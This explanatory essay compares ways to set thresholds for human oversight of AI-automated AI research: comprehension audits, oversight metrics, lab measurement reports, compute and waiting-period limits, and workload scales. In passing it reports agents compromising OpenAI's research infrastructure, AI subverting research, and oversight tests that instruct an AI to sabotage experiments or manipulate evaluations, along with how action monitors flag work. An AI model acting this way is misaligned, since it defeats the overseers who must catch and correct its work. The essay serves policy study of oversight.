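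Overseers need to understand the work, but they don't have to be able to do all of it by hand. A software engineer can forget a programming language's syntax but still has to know which conditions the program must always satisfy, how it can fail and why it is designed the way it is. Lin and colleagues suggest testing this understanding without AI assistance, for example by having engineers diagnose a bug deliberately inserted into code or trace the causes of a past incident.

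Lin and colleagues expect oversight to collapse abruptly once understanding falls below a threshold. They argue that AI assistance makes up for what people no longer understand as long as everything works, so people discover the gap only when an anomaly arises and they can't work out which assumption failed. This is plausible, but the argument rests mainly on related research, and they do not measure such a collapse. If understanding and oversight instead decline together gradually, any minimum will be a judgement about acceptable risk, like the limit of 100 slides a day for cytology screeners.

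Lin and colleagues also do not say how many questions an engineer must answer, who should ask them or what score is too low. They say that if people fall below the threshold, an institution should redesign the system, change the human role or move responsibility to somebody able to exercise it. But they do not specify what result would trigger any of these, so a regulator could not enforce the concept as it stands. They describe it as "abstract by design", so that each field can fill in the details, and say it is not a regulatory proposal.

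### How a comprehension audit works

In October 2026, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield proposed the *comprehension audit*, an independent oral examination of whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it, in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. If they fail, the company has to pause every release that depends on the work. Bodkin and colleagues know of no other published scheme for frontier AI that requires proof that the responsible people understand what they are building before development can continue.

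Proponents see an urgent need for such a test. By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. A person can supervise and approve work without understanding it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that year, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

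Suppose that four engineers at an AI company build a filter that removes test questions from a model's training data, so that the model can't score well by having seen the answers. Coding agents write most of the filter over three weeks, in about 400 changes. For the audit, these changes together are one *contribution*, a unit of work that changes the company's products or beliefs and for which someone is accountable. The engineers directed the agents and accepted the results, so they are accountable for the whole filter, including the parts the agents wrote.

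The auditors have technical expertise and long-term access to the company's code, documents and plans. Ideally they are outsiders whom the company did not select, which leaves them freer to give it a failing result. They follow code changes, experiments and upcoming releases, and can run a limited number of audits. They choose some contributions at random, enough to detect a given failure rate, and others because of their importance or because of warning signs such as a fall in review comments, which Bodkin and colleagues found in open-source AI projects. They pick the filter because the next large training run depends on it.

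The auditors prepare without telling the engineers. They read the code and the records of decisions, looking for signs that people understood the work when they approved it. If the auditors judged the risk to be low, they could write a short report instead of holding a meeting, unless the contribution had been chosen at random. But the filter has little documentation, so they schedule a meeting. The engineers learn of the audit only then, too late to cram. If the meeting doesn't happen within the allotted time, the company must treat the filter as though it had failed until it does.

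The meeting might last up to 90 minutes. The engineers may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or to produce answers. They must also disclose when an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the filter, because the auditors are assessing what they understood at the time. For each important question, at least one of them must be able to answer. How much they need to know depends on the subject:

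| Subject | Understanding required | Example from the filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture and design | Deep | Why does the filter compare phrases instead of meanings? |
| Behaviour of the code | Deep | What happens to a document that takes too long to check? |
| Process | Deep | Why did the team loosen the matching rule in the second week? |
| Key findings | Familiarity | How many test questions did the filter remove? |
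| Analysis of results | Familiarity | Why did one language lose more documents than the others? |
| Model internals and causes of model behaviour | Limited | Nobody has to explain why the trained model answers as it does |

The engineers explain the design well. When asked what happens to documents that take too long to check, their lead says the filter discards them. Another engineer opens the code and finds that the filter lets them through unchecked. An auditor asks how often this happened, and nobody knows.

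The auditors can give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass is for gaps in less important areas, or gaps left by a colleague who recently quit, and comes with a deadline for closing them. One critical gap is enough for a failure. The auditors fail the filter because it exists to keep test questions out, and the engineers did not know that some could get through.

The engineers see a draft of the report and can ask for corrections. They then appeal to an audit review board, arguing that such documents are rare, but the board upholds the grade. The board can order a new audit by a different team, but it should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, so that the engineers do not benefit from studying afterward.

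The company may not release any system that depends on the filter, including the model trained on the filtered data, even for internal use or during the appeal. An executive becomes responsible for the repair. The engineers count the unchecked documents, correct the code and show the auditors that they now understand it, and the auditors lift the restriction. If the same unit had failed repeatedly, it would have lost its authority to release anything, and the company would have had to withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards.

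### Examinations for reactor operators and pilots

Nuclear and aviation regulators have long required people to demonstrate understanding before licensing them. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 10 CFR Part 55, a reactor operator must pass a written examination and an operating test, which includes responding to faults in a simulator. Licensed operators then take an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination at least every two years. An applicant for a US private pilot's licence takes a written knowledge test, and later answers an examiner's questions on the ground before the two of them fly. The FAA's Airman Certification Standards list what the applicant must know and be able to do in each area, and an applicant who fails one area fails the test.

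Comprehension audits are most like the questions an examiner asks a pilot on the ground, and existing licences are good evidence that an industry can accept such an examination. But pilots and operators show general competence with a well-understood kind of machine, and their examiners work from a published syllabus. The filter's auditors would have to write new questions about a single piece of work that nobody had examined before. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems are less well understood than the systems existing licences cover. Decades of pilot examinations therefore provide little evidence about whether two auditors would give the filter the same grade.

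Results can depend on the examiner even when the test is well established. American airport screeners must pass an annual proficiency review to keep their jobs. GAO reports that the share who passed on the first attempt dipped in 2010. TSA officials said this was because the agency's own staff had replaced an outside contractor as examiners and scored less flexibly.

### What a passing grade would mean

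No AI company had piloted a comprehension audit when Bodkin and colleagues published their proposal, and they describe their grading rubrics as immature. They suggest a three-month, non-binding pilot in which two full-time auditors would conduct at least 22 audits. Excluding the auditors' initial training, the pilot would take about 1,000 hours of their time (roughly 45 per audit) and 150 hours of the company's (roughly 7 per audit). That is a small demand on a company but a large one on the few people qualified to do the audits.

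In the pilot, auditors would grade each subject separately, with a target of agreeing on at least 90% of ratings. This target may be too easy to meet, because two auditors who each passed 95% of subjects at random and failed the rest would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them. A better test would correct for chance agreement, or include some teams that the organisers knew had serious gaps.

The pilot would provide even less evidence about validity. If the auditors found few gaps, the staff might understand their work well, or the auditors might have missed gaps in their understanding. Bodkin and colleagues accept that the pilot could not distinguish between these explanations. Airports can compare TIP scores with results from covert tests. An AI company could similarly plant faults in the work of teams with good and bad audit grades, then check whether the teams with good grades caught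 more.

Understanding the work does not guarantee that people catch errors. In one of the proposal's fictional cases, an engineer sees a benchmark score swing by six points. The engineer repeats the test with a different random seed on another machine, gets a normal result and reports that one, without ever finding the cause of the swing. The repeat does not justify discarding the first result, as the engineer admits. The team still passes because the engineer can explain what was done and why, though it receives a recommendation to analyse errors more rigorously.

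Bodkin and colleagues deliberately leave poor judgement out of the grade. They want the grade to measure only understanding, and they think failing people for honest mistakes would encourage them to hide problems. Those are good reasons, but if the audit were the only threshold, the release would go ahead with an unsound result. A seeded-error test might catch this kind of mistake, but it would not show whether anyone could explain the system when it failed in a new way. Reactor operators must pass both a written examination and a simulator test, and a rule for AI development would probably need both kinds of evidence too.

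### How much people can be expected to understand

Bodkin and colleagues say the audit requires engineers to understand the code they accept, the decisions they make and the experiments they run, as research teams did before AI agents. It does not require them to know more about model internals than the rest of the industry does, so it is feasible even though nobody can fully explain why a large neural network behaves as it does. This limits what a pass shows, because a team could explain every step of a new training method while the resulting model had a dangerous tendency that nobody understood. Bodkin and colleagues say that the audits serve as an early warning and a brake, and do not make automated research safe.

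The audits could also produce scapegoats. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could not control. An engineer with hundreds of agents and a release deadline might be in that position. Bodkin and colleagues reply that engineers are supposed to control their own contributions, and that the audit holds the team responsible as a group. The company is not allowed to discipline anyone for a failure or count it against them in a performance review, and an executive has to make sure the problem is fixed. This is fairer than the practice at airports, which retrain or dismiss individuals. It would still be hard to enforce, because everyone in the meeting would know whose answer had delayed the release.

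Lin and colleagues go further, arguing that people should be accountable only for what they can verify and change, and that when a job makes this impossible, responsibility should pass to whoever designed the job. For the filter, that might mean asking why four engineers had to approve 400 changes in three weeks.

The hardest objection is that AI systems could do the reviewing, and might soon do it better than people. Bodkin and colleagues reply that AI review can assist people but should not replace them until someone shows it is adequate. They cite a 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They consider approval meaningless when the person giving it does not understand the work.

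This puts the burden of proof on AI review, but human review has not met that burden either. The bugs in Anthropic's retrospective test of its AI reviewer had all got past whatever checks the company had at the time. Seeded-error tests would allow a direct comparison, since evaluators could give people and AI reviewers the same planted faults. If the AI reviewers caught more, the argument for human review would have to rest on something other than catch rates, such as the risk that an AI reviewer has the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the code, or the need for someone who understands the reviewer's findings well enough to decide what to do about them.

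## The case against a threshold based on human oversight

Workload limits and tests of reviewers both require a measure of human oversight sound enough to justify stopping work. Many people who worry about oversight doubt that such a measure is possible. Some would measure as much as possible and publish the results, but leave the response to people who can weigh all the evidence. Others want a rule that takes effect automatically, but would base it on something easier to observe than oversight, such as elapsed time or computing power.

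### Fourteen metrics and no trigger

Chan and colleagues, who defined the oversight gap, also described fourteen metrics that a company could measure, grouped into four families by data source.

| Family | Metrics |
| --- | --- |
| Experiments | AI performance on research tasks; AI compared with people and with mixed teams; tests of oversight systems; tests for misaligned behaviour; computing power needed to reach a given performance |
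| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects by level of review; incidents in which AI subverted research |
| Organisation | Number and performance of researchers; how the company divides its computing power; computing's share of research spending; lists of what AI may do with and without approval |

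Chan and colleagues suggest that such data could help policymakers calibrate thresholds, but they set no value at which anyone would have to act. Many of the metrics track how much research AI does or how fast it improves, and four relate most directly to whether people are checking the work.

To measure how researchers spend their time, a company would install software that uses AI to classify the activity on each person's screen, such as writing code, designing experiments or reviewing AI output. It would report the mean and median share of time for each activity. These shares are a fairly direct measure of how much time people spend checking, but a poor measure of how well they check. The software cannot record mental effort, so an hour of hard concentration looks the same as an hour of scrolling. It also misses work done away from the screen, such as when an engineer works out what is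 wrong with an experiment while on a walk. The shares can also shift because the company changed its priorities. Staff may object to the surveillance.

The metric for defects by level of review uses a random sample of AI-generated work, such as code changes, analyses of experiments and logs of how a training run was monitored. For each item, the company records whether a person reviewed it, how thoroughly, and how much AI helped with the review. It also records any defects, how severe they were, and whether they were found during review, after review or only once the work was in use. Of the fourteen metrics, this one comes closest to measuring the oversight gap itself. If defects become more common while the amount of review stays the same, the work needs more oversight than it used to.

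Chan and colleagues also expect this metric to take a company the most effort. People can usually agree on what counts as a bug in code, but they may disagree about a flaw in a scientific paper, which might not surface until long after publication. Companies may also differ on how thorough a check must be to count as "review". The metric counts only the defects that somebody finds, so a company that stopped looking would report fewer of them. Chan and colleagues point out that existing checks may catch human errors better than AI errors. Comparing levels of review can also mislead, because a sensible company sends its riskiest changes for the most thorough review. Those changes may end up with more defects than the ones that got a glance, even if the review was excellent.

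In a test of oversight systems, the company instructs an AI to misbehave in a copy of its research environment, for example by sabotaging an experiment or manipulating an evaluation, and measures the share of these acts that its safeguards detect. This resembles the seeded-error tests at airports, except that the score covers the whole system, including automated monitors, so a high score could come entirely from software. Chan and colleagues classify the test as a measure of oversight capacity, because it takes place under controlled conditions and doesn't show how much checking happens in ordinary work. The test also doesn't show how often an AI would misbehave without being told to.

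Permission lists set out what AI systems may do and how much human approval each action requires. The actions might include changing production code, starting a training run or deploying a model. Companies that use agents have to make these decisions anyway, so producing the list takes comparatively little work. A longer list of actions that AI may take without approval suggests that the work needs more oversight, although a very reliable AI might need less. The main weakness is that a list records policy rather than practice. Managers may grant exceptions freely or approve everything without reading it.

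### Why the metrics belong together

Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together because none of them tracks automation or its effects perfectly, and one can make up for the weaknesses of another. They would worry, for example, if AI became more involved in high-stakes decisions while defects in its work became more common.

A single metric can hide a great deal. In an invented example, a company's agents triple their output of code changes between January and July. In the spring, the company revises its permission list so that agents can release routine changes without approval.

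| Measure | January | July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers' time spent reviewing AI output | 20% | 30% |
| Changes released after human review | 900 | 1,500 |
| Serious defects in reviewed changes | 9 (1%) | 15 (1%) |
| Changes released without human review | 100 | 1,500 |
| Serious defects in unreviewed changes | 3 (3%) | 45 (3%) |
| All serious defects | 12 | 60 |

Researchers spend 50% more time on review, and their reviews are as good as before. The defect rate for unreviewed changes is also the same. But five times as many serious defects get through, because half of the changes now go unreviewed. A rule that stopped work when review time fell, or when reviewed changes became less reliable, would never have taken effect. A rule based on total defects would have taken effect, but only after the defects were in use.

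Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics lag in this way, and that there may be much less opportunity to intervene by the time a worrying trend appears. The metrics may also track progress unevenly. If AI automates everything except the choice of research direction, people may still limit the pace, and automating that last task could sharply accelerate progress while barely changing the metrics. Companies would collect most of the data themselves and might define the categories differently, which would make it hard for outsiders to verify the data or compare it across companies.

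These limits are the best argument for measuring first and deciding on a response later. Someone who sees the whole table can ask why the unreviewed changes increased and whether they were as routine as the company believed. Setting a fixed trigger requires reducing the table to one or two numbers before anyone knows which ones matter.

Full publication may not be realistic, though. Chan and colleagues rate defect data as moderately to highly sensitive because it could expose weak oversight. For several other metrics, including subversion incidents and AI's role in high-stakes decisions, they recommend that governments create confidential reporting, perhaps with only industry-wide totals. The public might then learn how much work AI does but very little about how well people check it.

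### What Anthropic and OpenAI published

In September 2026 both companies released figures of this kind. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of AI research that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents and the division of computing power. Anthropic published the figures to show the public, outside evaluators and governments more of what happens inside the company, and it plans to have embedded evaluators monitor the figures.

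The finding that Claude leads 26% of the company's research and development is based on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) through assistance and collaboration to AL4 (AI leads) and AL5 (AI works with no human involvement). According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, the share that Claude led was below 1% in February, and by August more than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, with none at AL5.

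To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 at the finest level. Anthropic's own AI, Claude, then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. The index indicates how much work there is to oversee, but not how well the supervisors understand it.

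The oversight figures are more relevant to the question. One monitoring system checks agents' actions before they take effect and can block or change them. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that the system had blocked about one in 47,000 (0.002%), or more than 21,000 in total. A second system examines work that agents have finished. According to IT之家, it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to people.

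People see roughly one flagged transcript in 2,000. That could be a good use of their time if the software ranks transcripts well, but a serious weakness if it doesn't. They could find out by also reading a random sample of lower-ranked transcripts. The rate of blocked actions is just as hard to interpret on its own. If it halves next year, the agents may have become safer, the monitor may have become worse at spotting danger, or the agents may be taking many more harmless actions.

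Anthropic examined how it divided its computing power between AI development and safety research during one week of July. It cautioned that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, so the split doesn't directly measure how much effort goes into safety. A required minimum share for safety would therefore be a strange rule, since a company could meet it by running large, wasteful safety experiments.

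OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures the amount of agent work more directly. Before June, agents in the company's research organisation ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. That is an average of nearly 25 hours of agent work per researcher per workday. A researcher who spent half the day checking it would have less than ten minutes for each hour of agent work.

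Use varied widely around the average. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. A company-wide average could be well within a threshold even if the company's heaviest users had far more agents than they could follow.

OpenAI also counted human interventions. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one. This is evidence that people were still steering the longer tasks, but it is weaker evidence of oversight, because an intervention may be a careful correction or just an answer to an agent that got stuck. In November, OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, also examined where researchers spend their time, one of the things Chan and colleagues wanted companies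 to track.

Neither company attached a trigger to its September figures. Anthropic's safety policy has a separate threshold for automated research, which concerns the speed of AI progress. OpenAI promised to slow or stop if it found that going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk, but did not say what value of any of its measures would count as unacceptable. It could point out that it had already acted without such a value. After discovering on 20 July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy.

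Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in an essay published the same weekend. As Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Pachocki wrote that the scaling of AI "has to be constrained by our confidence in safety" and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. He also wanted the companies' safety frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors and governments enforcing them. The pace of scaling would then depend on confidence, but two executives can look at the same evidence and reach different levels of confidence, especially if one of them has a model to release.

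### Researchers' doubts about red lines

AI researchers disagree about whether fixed limits work at all. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers from frontier companies, universities and elsewhere, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the group was divided on red lines, which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments when crossed. Almost all favoured some form of transparency.

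The objection most relevant to oversight comes from a forecasting researcher at a nonprofit, who said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. Suppose the real concern is that nobody at a company could tell if its training process went wrong. A regulator can't enforce a rule written in those terms, but it can require reviewers to catch 80% of planted faults. A company might meet that standard and still not understand its training process.

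Other participants worried that a limit might come too early and block useful work, or come too late to help. One researcher at a frontier company thought that any fixed capability threshold would look silly in hindsight, because AI might cross it without much happening. Another expected verification to be "a nightmare". Five participants clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds, and often said so before the interviewers asked. One of them wanted mandatory reporting so that people could make informed decisions as the technology developed.

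A former frontier company researcher described a red line as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which summarizes the trade-off well. A fixed rule does not adapt when circumstances change, but it also leaves no room for an exception the week before a launch.

The interviews are much more useful for their arguments than as a measure of how common each opinion is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, did not sample at random, and do not report how many shared the forecaster's view. They asked about red lines for autonomous research, not thresholds on human oversight, but the forecaster's argument applies to both. It also applies to the limits on time and computing power that some critics of oversight thresholds prefer.

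### Limits on time and computing power

In his November essay, Amodei sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The speed limits are meant to let development continue while preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

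Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Parekh adds that the company is delaying the first main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

A waiting period sets a minimum length for each turn of the self-improvement loop. If a company needs each new model to build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, even if training takes no time. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for the law would be much stricter.

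| Wait after each model | Most generations possible in a year | Total waiting over six generations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 26 | 84 days |
| 60 days | 6 | 360 days |
| 90 days | 4 | 540 days |

The column for six generations follows an assumption by the mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes, optimistically in his view, that AI needs six more generations of Claude to reach dangerous levels once self-improvement takes off. He considers 14 days so inadequate that the offer nearly leaves him speechless. The real delay could be shorter than the table suggests, since a company can continue research with its previous model while it waits. But Anthropic calls the 14 days an experiment and a first small step. The objection is to the length of the wait, and a longer wait would work in the same way.

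An evaluator can check such a wait from the company's records without judging anyone's understanding. Somebody must still judge which models advance the frontier and which research improves capabilities. A project to make models follow instructions more reliably, for example, might count as safety work, capability work or both. These questions are easier than whether an engineer understands a training run, but a company in a hurry would have reason to answer them in its own favour.

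Lifland and colleagues (2026) propose caps on computing power together with a mandatory lag. A cap has the advantage that computing is physical and expensive, and companies already track it closely to plan their spending. A regulator could lower the cap to slow development without knowing whether any particular team was keeping up.

On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. By these figures, the total fell by about 2%. This was one week at one company, under a security restriction and not a cap, but it suggests that limiting one class of model mostly moves computing to others,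 and that a cap intended to slow research as a whole would have to cover all of it.

A fixed cap on computing power avoids the problem of measuring people, but it also becomes looser over time and matches the risk less closely. If researchers find a way to reach the same performance with half the computing power, a company can do twice as much under the old limit. Chan and colleagues include the computing power needed for a given performance among their fourteen metrics, and a regulator would need something like it to know when to lower the cap.

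### Human approval as a weak foundation

The people who prefer these limits can also argue that human approval is too inconsistent to base a rule on. Ben Green made the most developed version of this argument about government algorithms, which help decide matters such as who receives benefits or bail. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee such algorithms and concluded from research on human judgement that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and do both inconsistently.

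Green's second criticism, which is more troubling for a governance threshold, is that requiring human oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable, because officials can point to the person in charge of it. That person also becomes what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the system's failures while the agency and the company that sold the system avoid scrutiny. In AI development, a rule that let training continue whenever enough people had approved it could give a dangerous project official approval. On this view, a bad oversight threshold would be worse than none, because without it nobody would have had reason to think the work was safe.

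This is a strong case against rules that merely require a person to approve something, but a weaker one against rules that test whether the person can catch mistakes. Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned form of human oversight works, before the public reviews the decision. Requiring a company to show that its reviewers can catch planted faults before it relies on those reviewers would be a similar demand. The algorithms in Green's study also advise on one case at a time, such as a single defendant, and overseeing them is quite different from supervising agents that write thousands of lines of code.

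### The replies

Supporters of an oversight threshold object that publishing figures without a trigger obliges nobody to act. If Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose from 26% to 60%, or the number of transcripts that people read each week fell from 50 to 5, publication alone would not require the company to slow down. It may still have some effect, because customers, investors and legislators can react to a bad number, and a company that has published a figure once will find it awkward to stop. But those pressures take time to work, and Chan and colleagues' own point about lagging indicators makes the delay more serious. If the trend becomes visible late, a response that people agreed on in advance has a real advantage over a debate that starts when the figures come out.

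OpenAI's two-week pause supports both sides of the argument. The company responded quickly to a specific event that no formula had covered, and a trigger based on any of its September measures would probably have missed that event. But the company also decided for itself when to pause, what to exempt and when to resume. Without an agreed standard, an outside evaluator would have had little basis for objecting if OpenAI had resumed after two days.

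A limit on capability or computing power, which some would use instead, doesn't show whether anyone understands the work. A company can stay well under a cap, or wait out its 14 days, and still train a model with code that none of its engineers could explain. Amodei would pair the speed limit with testing, audits and embedded evaluators, which should catch some of this. But tests of a model may not reveal that the staff have lost track of how they built it, and an evaluator who notices would need some standard for how much understanding is enough.

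Defenders of time and computing limits can accept this and still prefer them. They may think that slower development gives people a better chance to understand the work, and that a dependable rule with a modest benefit is better than an ambitious one that nobody can apply fairly. That position is reasonable for a first law but harder to defend when the law needs adjusting. Somebody will have to decide whether a 14-day wait should become 60 or 90 days, and it would be odd to decide without finding out how much of the new model's work people manage to check during the wait.

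## Whether workload and situation-awareness scores are valid and reliable

To find out how people cope during such a wait, a regulator could start with existing scores for mental workload and situation awareness. Engineers use these scores to choose between displays or crew sizes, which only requires knowing which option is better. A governance threshold would need a score that means "too much work" or "too little awareness" without such a comparison, whoever takes the test.

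### Rating the workload

The most common workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Someone who has just finished a task rates it on six scales, each running from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. The person then sees all 15 pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. Each scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5. In NASA's 1986 manual, the overall score is the sum of the weighted ratings divided by 15, the sum of the weights.

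The numbers below are invented, for an engineer who has spent a morning reviewing code.

| Scale | What the engineer rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering, searching | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | Pushing, pulling and other bodily activity | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
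| Performance | Success at the task (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | How hard the engineer had to work | 65 | 3 | 195 |
| Frustration | Irritation, stress, discouragement | 35 | 1 | 35 |
| Total | | 300 | 15 | 990 |

The engineer's workload score is 990 ÷ 15 = 66. Suppose a colleague gives the same six ratings but thinks performance and frustration contributed most. With weights of 5 for performance, 4 for frustration, 3 for effort, 2 for mental demand, 1 for temporal demand and 0 for physical demand, the colleague's score is 51.

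Many researchers skip the paired comparisons and average the six ratings, which gives both engineers a score of 50. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) notes that researchers have justified this shortcut by the high correlation between the two kinds of score, but warns that they can differ greatly in particular cases. In *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (2006), Hart, who helped develop the scale, surveyed 550 studies that used or reviewed it. Twenty-nine of them compared the two methods and found the simple average more sensitive, less sensitive or equally sensitive, "so it seems you can take your pick". That is reasonable for comparing two cockpits, but under a rule with a limit of 60, the first engineer would have to stop if the company used weights and could carry on if it didn't.

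An older alternative, the US Air Force's Subjective Workload Assessment Technique (SWAT), has only three scales: time load, mental effort and psychological stress. People rate each as low, medium or high. Beforehand, they sort cards showing all 27 possible combinations in order of workload, and a statistical procedure turns that order into a scale from 0 to 100.

### Measuring spare attention and bodily responses

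Questionnaires depend on what people notice and are willing to report, so researchers also look for signs of workload that don't rely on self-report. In a *secondary-task* test, a person does the main job while also doing something simple, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. If the person presses more slowly or misses some lights, the main job is probably taking more attention.

The result depends on the choice of second task. In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) describe a theory that people have several separate pools of attention, such as one for seeing and one for hearing. This would explain why a driver can listen to directions more easily than read them. If the theory is right, an engineer whose eyes are fully occupied by code might still respond promptly to a beep, and the test would miss the overload. The second task also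 interrupts the first, which makes it hard to use during work that matters.

Researchers can collect physiological measures continuously without interrupting the person being measured. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records electrical activity in the brain, and an electrocardiogram records the heartbeat, whose timing tends to vary less during mental effort. Ultrasound can track blood flow to the brain, near-infrared light can track oxygen in the tissue behind the forehead, and a camera can record where the eyes rest and for how long. However, many of these signals also respond to things other than workload. Heart rate, for example, can rise because of a difficult bug, a flight of stairs or an argument.

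### Questions about the situation

Mica Endsley, whose three levels of situation awareness most researchers use, also devised the best-known way of measuring it, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The researcher freezes a simulation at a random moment, blanks the screens and asks questions. An air traffic controller might have to say which aircraft are climbing (perception), which have strayed from their cleared route (understanding) and which two will soon be too close together (anticipation). The score is the share of answers that match the simulator's record.

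In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and colleagues introduced in 1998, the person keeps working with the screens on. The researcher asks one question at a time and records how long the person takes to answer correctly. The reasoning is that a good controller knows exactly where to look for an altitude and doesn't need to memorise it. The controller usually signals readiness before each question, and the delay before that signal roughly indicates workload.

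The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is a self-rating. People rate the demands on their attention, the supply of attention they had available and their understanding of the situation. The score is:

SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

In a short version of SART with one seven-point scale for each part, a controller who rates understanding at 5, demand at 6 and supply at 4 scores 5 − (6 − 4) = 3. If traffic thins and demand falls to 3, the score doubles to 6, although the controller understands the situation no better. SART therefore mixes awareness with workload. As with any self-rating of awareness, people also can't take into account what they have failed to notice, so a controller who has overlooked an aircraft may feel completely in command.

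Endsley, who runs the consulting firm SA Technologies, compared the two kinds of measure in a 2020 meta-analysis, *The divergence of objective and subjective situation awareness*. It found that how aware people feel is a poor guide to how many questions about the situation they can answer correctly. SART scores therefore can't be used as evidence of what an overseer knows, though they may still help identify overconfident people.

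### Whether the scores are repeatable

The developers of NASA-TLX had people rate the workload of easy and hard versions of three laboratory tasks and repeated the study four weeks later. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.83, which is good for a questionnaire that takes about a minute. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), a review by researchers at George Mason University, found that the scale meets only 38% of the database's guidelines for developing a questionnaire and that the official manual gives no reliability figure.

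In the same laboratory study, people gave their ratings aloud, on paper and on a computer. The three sets of ratings correlated at 0.94 or higher, but the computer ratings were on average 7 points higher than the paper ones. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change a correlation, so the formats could rank the tasks in nearly the same order and still produce different scores. If a company replaced its paper forms with software, its average score could rise from 56 to 63 and cross a limit of 60 without any change in the work.

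The tasks were also practised and stayed the same for a month, which is about the easiest case for a reliability study. An engineer who reviews different code every week can't repeat the test under identical conditions. If the engineer's score moves from 45 to 60, either the work has become harder or the measure is unstable, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell which.

Researchers haven't agreed on which instrument to use to measure situation awareness. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Mantua, 2023) reports that military programmes commonly require a new system to maintain or improve its operators' situation awareness, but each programme measures it differently because there is no standard method. *Situation awareness measurement* (Salmon) reviewed the available techniques for use in military command and control and concluded that there was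 not yet a valid and reliable one. Part of the problem is that each technique is based on its own theory of situation awareness. SAGAT, for example, matches Endsley's three levels, and *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems* (Salmon) points out that someone who holds a different view of awareness will struggle to find a measure that fits it.

### Workload measures that disagree with one another

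If workload is a single thing, people who are overloaded according to one good measure should also be overloaded according to another. *The Psychometrics Of Mental Workload* (Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2015) tested this on 150 people who operated a simulated unmanned vehicle in four scenarios. They watched for threats, for changes on a display, or for both at once. The researchers recorded brain activity, heartbeat, blood flow, oxygen and eye movements, and asked participants to rate their workload.

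Several of the measures responded to differences between scenarios. For example, how long people's eyes rested on one spot distinguished one task from two. Individual measures were also reliable, but they were only weakly related to one another. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a shared quantity behind several measures, and found no general workload factor. *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial* (Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and colleagues, 2014) reported that the physiological data contained several factors, each limited to one bodily system. Heart measures were related to other heart measures, for instance, but gave little information about the brain.

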